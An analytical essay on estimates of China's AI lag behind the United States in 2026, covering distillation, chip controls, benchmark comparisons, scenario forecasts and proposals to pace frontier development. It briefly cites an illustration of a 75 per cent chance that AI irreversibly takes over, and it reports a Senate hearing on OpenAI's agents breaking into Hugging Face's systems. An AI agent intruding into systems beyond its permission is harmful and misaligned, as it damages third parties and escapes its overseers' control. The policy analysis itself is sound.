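A day earlier, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) had attributed the number to researchers at DeepSeek. It reported that in October they had internally estimated their lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if they lost all access to distillation. The article named no source for this.

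The nine months are therefore a conditional forecast about one company, DeepSeek, which by then did not have China's best-rated model. The estimate's only figure for the present is three to six months, the same range DeepSeek had published with V4 in April. By its own estimate, DeepSeek's lag had not changed in half a year. The headline also linked the nine months to export controls, but the condition The News International reported was only about distillation.

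If the report is accurate, a Chinese lab itself estimated that losing distillation would add three to six months to the lag. Such estimates are rarer than estimates of the lag itself. The lab did not write this one to impress customers or officials, though someone may have had a reason to pass it on.

The condition had not been met by the end of November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, summarised a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy, and that Moonshot had responded by distilling Google's and Meta's instead. A person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. Nine days earlier, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) had said that Chinese developers' use of distillation was broadening, and warned that it could undercut the chip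 controls.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One of the article's two anonymous sources attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

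The second pressure was on computing power. From 19 November, data centres outside China needed an American licence to give Chinese companies access to large clusters of advanced chips. The News International put the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100s, far below the 50,000 chips of that generation that DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that the company gave up a contract for a data centre in Indonesia in the week the rule was announced.

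Moonshot expected that a complete loss of overseas computing would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. The effect on the lag can be worked out, because a lag grows by a day for every day without a new model. Suppose a lab is always four months behind when it releases a model:

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
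|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 10 months |

Doubling the interval adds three months to the average even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A model that came out six months late, with no improvement in the meantime, would be ten months behind at release. China's lag would grow less than this because other Chinese labs release models too, and Moonshot followed K3 with the improved K3.1 Pro after only 14 weeks. Z.ai is also less exposed, because it has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

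tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, drew a wider conclusion on 1 December. They divided Chinese capability into what comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and what comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They wanted American companies to be able to slow down for safety, and so asked what the gap would be if they did. The usual lag can't answer this. If much of China's progress depends on American models, a slower American frontier would slow China as well, and a lag of three months would leave more room for a pause than it seems to. Nobody has measured how large that share is, and the DeepSeek estimate is only a hint.

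### Raschka's three months

On 3 December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so China now led by a wide margin in open-weight models, where the United States had once led with Meta's Llama.

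Raschka's three months for K3.1 Pro is roughly double the 1.2 to 1.6 months estimated for K3 in July, but part of the difference may be the time since K3.1 Pro's release. The model was six weeks old on 3 December, and if Raschka counted up to that day, its lag at release was a little over a month and a half, almost the same as K3's. Artificial Analysis had also introduced a new version of its index in October, so the two figures are based on slightly different tests.

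In July scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index were 2.9 months apart, and he wrote that later Chinese models would show whether K3 was a break in the trend or an outlier. Raschka's estimate of three months is almost exactly what the old trend implied, which suggests that K3 was an outlier. But if half of those three months are waiting time, K3.1 Pro kept the position K3 had reached, and July's gain lasted.

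Raschka's estimate of three months comes from a broad index that favours agents and coding, Epoch's six to seven months cover only cybersecurity, and the nine months in Ahmed's headline apply to a future in which DeepSeek can no longer distil. Raschka's estimate therefore doesn't contradict the other two, and none of the three is evidence that the lag grew between July and December.

### Forecasts that can be scored

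Few people who discuss the lag make predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, made one when it predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Under the criteria in the report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a Chinese model has to come first on a broad and widely followed ranking, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index, and stay there through routine updates. First place in a narrow category is not enough. The report's 2026 edition, due in October, was to assess the prediction.

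Chinese models came close to that threshold but did not reach it. K3 ranked first in WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models, and GLM-5.2 ranked first in agentic coding, but the rules exclude such narrow categories. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third in July and K3.1 Pro fourth in October. In the Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". The investor Tunguz (2026) observed that open and closed models had similar general ratings on Arena for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 put closed models ahead again.

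The prediction requires China to take the lead, which is harder than keeping the lag short. If China always stayed five weeks behind, it would never come first as long as the leader kept releasing models. Metaculus users correctly expected in 2023 that China would have a frontier AI lab before 2026, but that question only required China to get close to the lead.

K3 also produced a small forecasting contest with a clear result. Before Epoch had tested the model, several people guessed its ECI.

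| Forecast of K3's ECI | Value | Epoch's score in September |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01's readers | 158–159 | 157.3 |
| The commentator Teortaxes | 157–158 | 157.3 |
| scaling01's own guess | 156–157 | 157.3 |
| scaling01's formula, from the Artificial Analysis score | 158.3 | 157.3 |
| scaling01's calculation from the first benchmark results | 155.5 | 157.3 |

Teortaxes was right. scaling01 had expected the calculation from actual results to be more accurate than the formula, but the calculation was off by 1.8 points and the formula by only 1.0. The frontier advances 1.8 points in a month and a half, which is as long as K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Because Epoch refits every score when it adds results, some of that error may come from changes in the scale rather than from the forecast.

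scaling01's longer forecasts are still open. If his trends on the Artificial Analysis index continue, Moonshot will overtake Anthropic in February 2027, and Chinese models as a group will pass American ones late that year. On the ECI, his lines for the two countries never cross.

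## What scenario authors assumed after the new evidence, late 2025 to autumn 2026

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the AI Futures Project posted three updates to its forecasts of when AI would automate programming. It gave a figure for China's lag only in passing, in August 2026, when it put American AI four to eight months ahead. That range is centred on the six-month lead in *AI 2027*. Nine months before the August estimate, one of the scenario's authors had written of a lead of one to two years.

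### One to two years, from a tenfold compute lead

In November 2025, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander put American computing power at ten times China's in the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and treated this as a lead of one to two years. The *AI 2027* team had earlier assumed a fivefold American advantage in computing power and a Chinese lag of three to six months.

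Alexander did not present his figure as a revision. Much of the difference from the *Why America Wins* figure arises because he compared national totals, while *Why America Wins* compared the largest project in each country after China had pooled its chips. His conversion agrees with the simple formula for turning a compute ratio into time, which gives 12 to 23 months for a tenfold advantage at the leading company's projected growth.

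Alexander's estimate of a one-to-two-year lag is still longer than the evidence supports. Epoch's average lag was seven months, and adding three months for unreleased models would bring it only to ten. Leaks can't explain the difference, because his estimate already includes them. In his account, smuggled chips and stolen methods keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

Alexander estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead. The bills then under discussion required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the testing would cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost to about 1 per cent of the cost of training, and he allowed another 1 per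 cent for future rules. That total of 2 per cent would reduce a tenfold advantage to a 9.8-fold one.

His rate of one to two years for each factor of ten makes it possible to express this and his other cases in months.

| Case | American compute advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| China can no longer smuggle chips | 31 to 1 | 18–36 months |
| smuggling continues | 10 to 1 | 12–24 months |
| smuggling continues, safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3–6 days less than that |
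| smuggling continues, safety rules double training costs | 5 to 1 | 8–17 months |
| the United States sells China advanced chips | about 2 to 1 | 4–7 months |

The doubled costs come from an objection Alexander raised himself, that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. The lead would then shrink by four to seven months, a serious loss. But selling advanced chips would shrink it by eight to 17 months, and he complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported the sales. The ratios for smuggling and sales come from projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. Those ratios would take time to show up in each country's total compute. The conversion overstates the measured lag, so the months in the table are probably too high, but the order of the policies doesn't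 depend on the conversion.

He also thought China hoped to put slightly worse models to work sooner in factories, drones and robots rather than build the best models, and that a lead of a few months in model quality would not help the United States much in those areas.

### Checking the six months

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded only the part of *AI 2027* set in 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It quoted the sentence that introduces DeepCent but did not grade China's position.

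The group's lower estimate of the lead among the top American companies, zero to two months, also affects China's role in the story. A company that pauses alone will lose its lead to an American rival long before a Chinese lab catches up. China's lag then matters mainly for how long the US government could hold back all American companies at once.

The claim that DeepCent would be six months behind was for mid-2026. It describes an internal lag, whereas the measurements are benchmark-parity lags between released models. In May, CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months. The lag behind Epoch's trend line was 6.4 months when Qwen3.7-Max came out on 19 May and about five months when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. On 30 June it would have been 7.8 months, if no other Chinese model had beaten Qwen3.7-Max by then.

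Adding zero to three months for unreleased American models gives an internal lag of five to 11 months. The six months in *AI 2027* is near the low end of that range, so the forecast was good, though perhaps a little generous to China. The Artificial Analysis index suggests the opposite, that the forecast overestimated China's lag. On that index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June and K3 only 1.2 months behind in July, so even with three months added, only GLM-5.2 reaches six.

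A six-month lag also amounted to less research than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, and by the end of 2025 the speed-up had only reached about the level the project originally assumed for the scenario's start.

### Chinese chips and a delay to 2040

The group expected AI to go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, assuming the slower pace and allowing for slower growth in computing power. It had earlier conceded that China would be in a strong position if AI only began to speed up its own development in the 2030s. How long the American lead lasts therefore depends partly on when China can make its own advanced chips.

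*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, June 2026) estimates when China will have its own lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometre class. More advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML.

They used ASML's history in two ways. One method takes the time the industry needed to get from early development to commercial production and adds it to China's start date. The other matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. For example, they judged that a Chinese DUV prototype of 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and its customer TSMC took 11 years to produce such chips commercially. Adding those intervals to 2025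 gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

| Large-scale commercial production with Chinese machines | From the industry's history | From the closest ASML machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre chips, immersion DUV | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5-nanometre chips, EUV | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates, based on one company's history, are starting points for a forecast. China could move faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, can hire ASML's former employees and can use AI. It could move more slowly because its suppliers are weaker and its chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. Low and colleagues pointed out that ASML's EUV machines were in some sense pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

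They stated no lag between AI models and left open the effect on the compute gap. China can already make some 7-nanometre chips on imported machines. Their dates still fit Alexander's guess that China could compete seriously on compute from about 2035. He expected China to take a large lead after that because of cheaper chips, more electricity and a stronger manufacturing base.

Three weeks later the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group described it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

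Plan A's ten-year delay includes the years in which Low and colleagues expect Chinese lithography to mature. Alexander, who is not one of the plan's six authors, had already argued in a footnote to his November essay that a treaty stopping only AI would leave China stronger when it ended, because the United States is focused on building AI while China is focused on developing chips. He thought a fair treaty would have to wait five to ten years, restrict Chinese chip development too, or compensate the United States in some other way.

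### Four to eight months, or a year if America stops

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier", or control how quickly AI becomes more capable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed ways for the government to start domestically. They put the American "raw capabilities lead" at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They did not explain how they reached either number or say whether the lead included unreleased models.

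The four to eight months are a backward-looking lag (how long ago American companies were at China's level), and the year is a forward-looking one (how long China would take to reach the American level if American companies stopped). Together they imply that China would advance at only a third to two-thirds of the recent American pace after the stop. Lifland and colleagues expected this slowdown because much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

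This better explains why China would struggle to overtake America during a halt than why it would take so long to catch up. In their simplest proposal, a temporary pause, American companies could use all their computing power to serve customers. Chinese labs could still copy the companies' best public models, and would lose that help only once they had caught up.

The benchmark scores also point to a lag of less than a year, at least for models that outsiders know about. At Moonshot's rate of improvement, Kimi K3 was a little over three months behind Mythos Preview. The lag would reach a year only if Moonshot's progress slowed by almost three-quarters or American labs had much better undisclosed models.

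Lifland and colleagues thought domestic pacing could gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In their illustration, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that it irreversibly takes over. Careful regulation might reduce that risk to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. They translated this into a risk limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three leading companies. That works if the process still takes 18 months, but if pacing adds a year, the limit has to fall to about 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total risk at 40 per cent.

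One of their proposals was to let companies use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If China is four to eight months behind, as they estimated, Chinese labs would then have better AI assistants than American researchers were allowed to use, although the United States would still have more chips.

Their main proposal would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which they would have to publish. That leaves 5 per cent for making AI more capable, which the group counted as 10 because some safety research also improves capabilities. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) also suggested 10 per cent in his spoken statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, which did not mention China. That would be down from the roughly half that OpenAI and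 Anthropic were estimated to use for AI research.

Whether the United States would keep its lead after such a cut depends on the disputed ratio of American to Chinese compute. If Chinese companies also spend half their computing power on research and don't make the same cut, Alexander's tenfold advantage would still leave American companies with twice as much research compute as China. With the fivefold advantage the team had used before, the two countries would be level. Chinese companies may well spend less than half on research, since Lin Junyang said in January that serving customers took up most of China's compute.

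### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, sets out two futures that differ mainly in American policy. If the United States tightens its controls, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. China doesn't have anything like the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If the United States leaves the loopholes open, Chinese models are "only a few months behind". The introduction goes further and has China catching up and "even overtaking America".

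Anthropic estimated the lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". The model gap in the scenario with loopholes is therefore close to the present one, and the damage comes from how China uses its models. Chinese companies and the army adopt AI faster, state hackers get into more American infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world.

Anthropic attributed the short lag to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. Without these, Chinese labs would depend on domestic chipmakers, which Anthropic expected to fall further behind. It cited an analysis that put Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimated that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute.

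Alexander's conversion equates an 11-fold advantage with a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly Anthropic's range. Anthropic did not show how it arrived at that range, and the conversion is weak support for it because Alexander thought the ratio was already ten when the measured lag was about seven months. To reach that range, closing the loopholes would have to add at least five months to the measured lag. DeepSeek's reported estimate of its own position suggests that losing distillation would extend its lag to nine months, so the chip controls would have to add the rest.

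Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the policies it recommends. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a statement to the Senate by Anthropic's head of national security, describes the company as the fourth-most valuable private company in the world. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and government support for exporting American AI. The first two would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the last would help it find customers. The 12 to 24 months figure therefore deserves close scrutiny, though Alexander also wanted strict chip controls and was not selling a model.

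### Racing to keep a short lead, or bargaining with one

People who want the United States to race argue that it can easily lose a short lead. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both worried in June 2026 about China eroding the American advantage. Anthropic argued that even a few months could matter because a government could put a new military or hacking capability to use within weeks. By this reasoning, if a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, China could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the security flaws.

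Alexander answered that the safety rules actually proposed would cause a delay of days, not months. Lifland and colleagues were proposing a much longer delay, so they needed a stronger answer. They argued that China might choose to slow down too, and that if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before China took the lead. They also argued that the experience would be useful for a later international agreement even if China didn't slow down.

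The plan to speed up again depends on the government seeing the danger in time. Estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag ranged from two to eight months, and Kimi K3 cut the lag behind Epoch's trend line from about eight months to five in a day. A government with at most a year to use would have to reserve several months for such surprises, and would also need time to restart its companies' research.

Lifland and colleagues' best argument for advancing more slowly is that it could give American companies time to improve their security, leaving the United States with a longer lead when it mattered most. The companies could not yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon after it existed. *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind. The argument holds only if security improves in that time, since a pause alone does not make stolen models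 harder to run.

Senators were also split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The disagreement came up at the subcommittee hearing where Kokotajlo spoke, which examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

For supporters of a negotiated slowdown, a short lead means the United States can achieve little alone. If it can pause for only a year, and the safety problems take longer to solve, it needs China to pause as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. IFP made a smaller request in 2026, asking the US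 government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

The usual reply is that China will bargain only with a country that is ahead. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States led. Anthropic also thought useful talks were most likely when the American lead was large, and argued that a close race makes companies rush their safety tests and governments reluctant to regulate.

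A large lead gives the United States more to offer and more to threaten with, but less reason to make a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American president rejects China's concessions for that reason. A large lead also doesn't make anyone safer unless the leader uses some of it for safety. None of Anthropic's three policy requests would slow down an American company.

A disagreement about what the winner gets underlies the argument about months. Anthropic's case assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to direct it, for good or ill. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He therefore wanted to explore a narrow agreement with China that could be suitably verified. If he is right that nobody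 can win, a six-month lead is worth very little, and a two-year lead is useful mainly as time to make the technology safe.

Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to slow frontier AI development, but that none had meaningfully done so. He wanted the government to intervene and proposed judging the result by whether progress towards automated AI research slowed at Anthropic and OpenAI.
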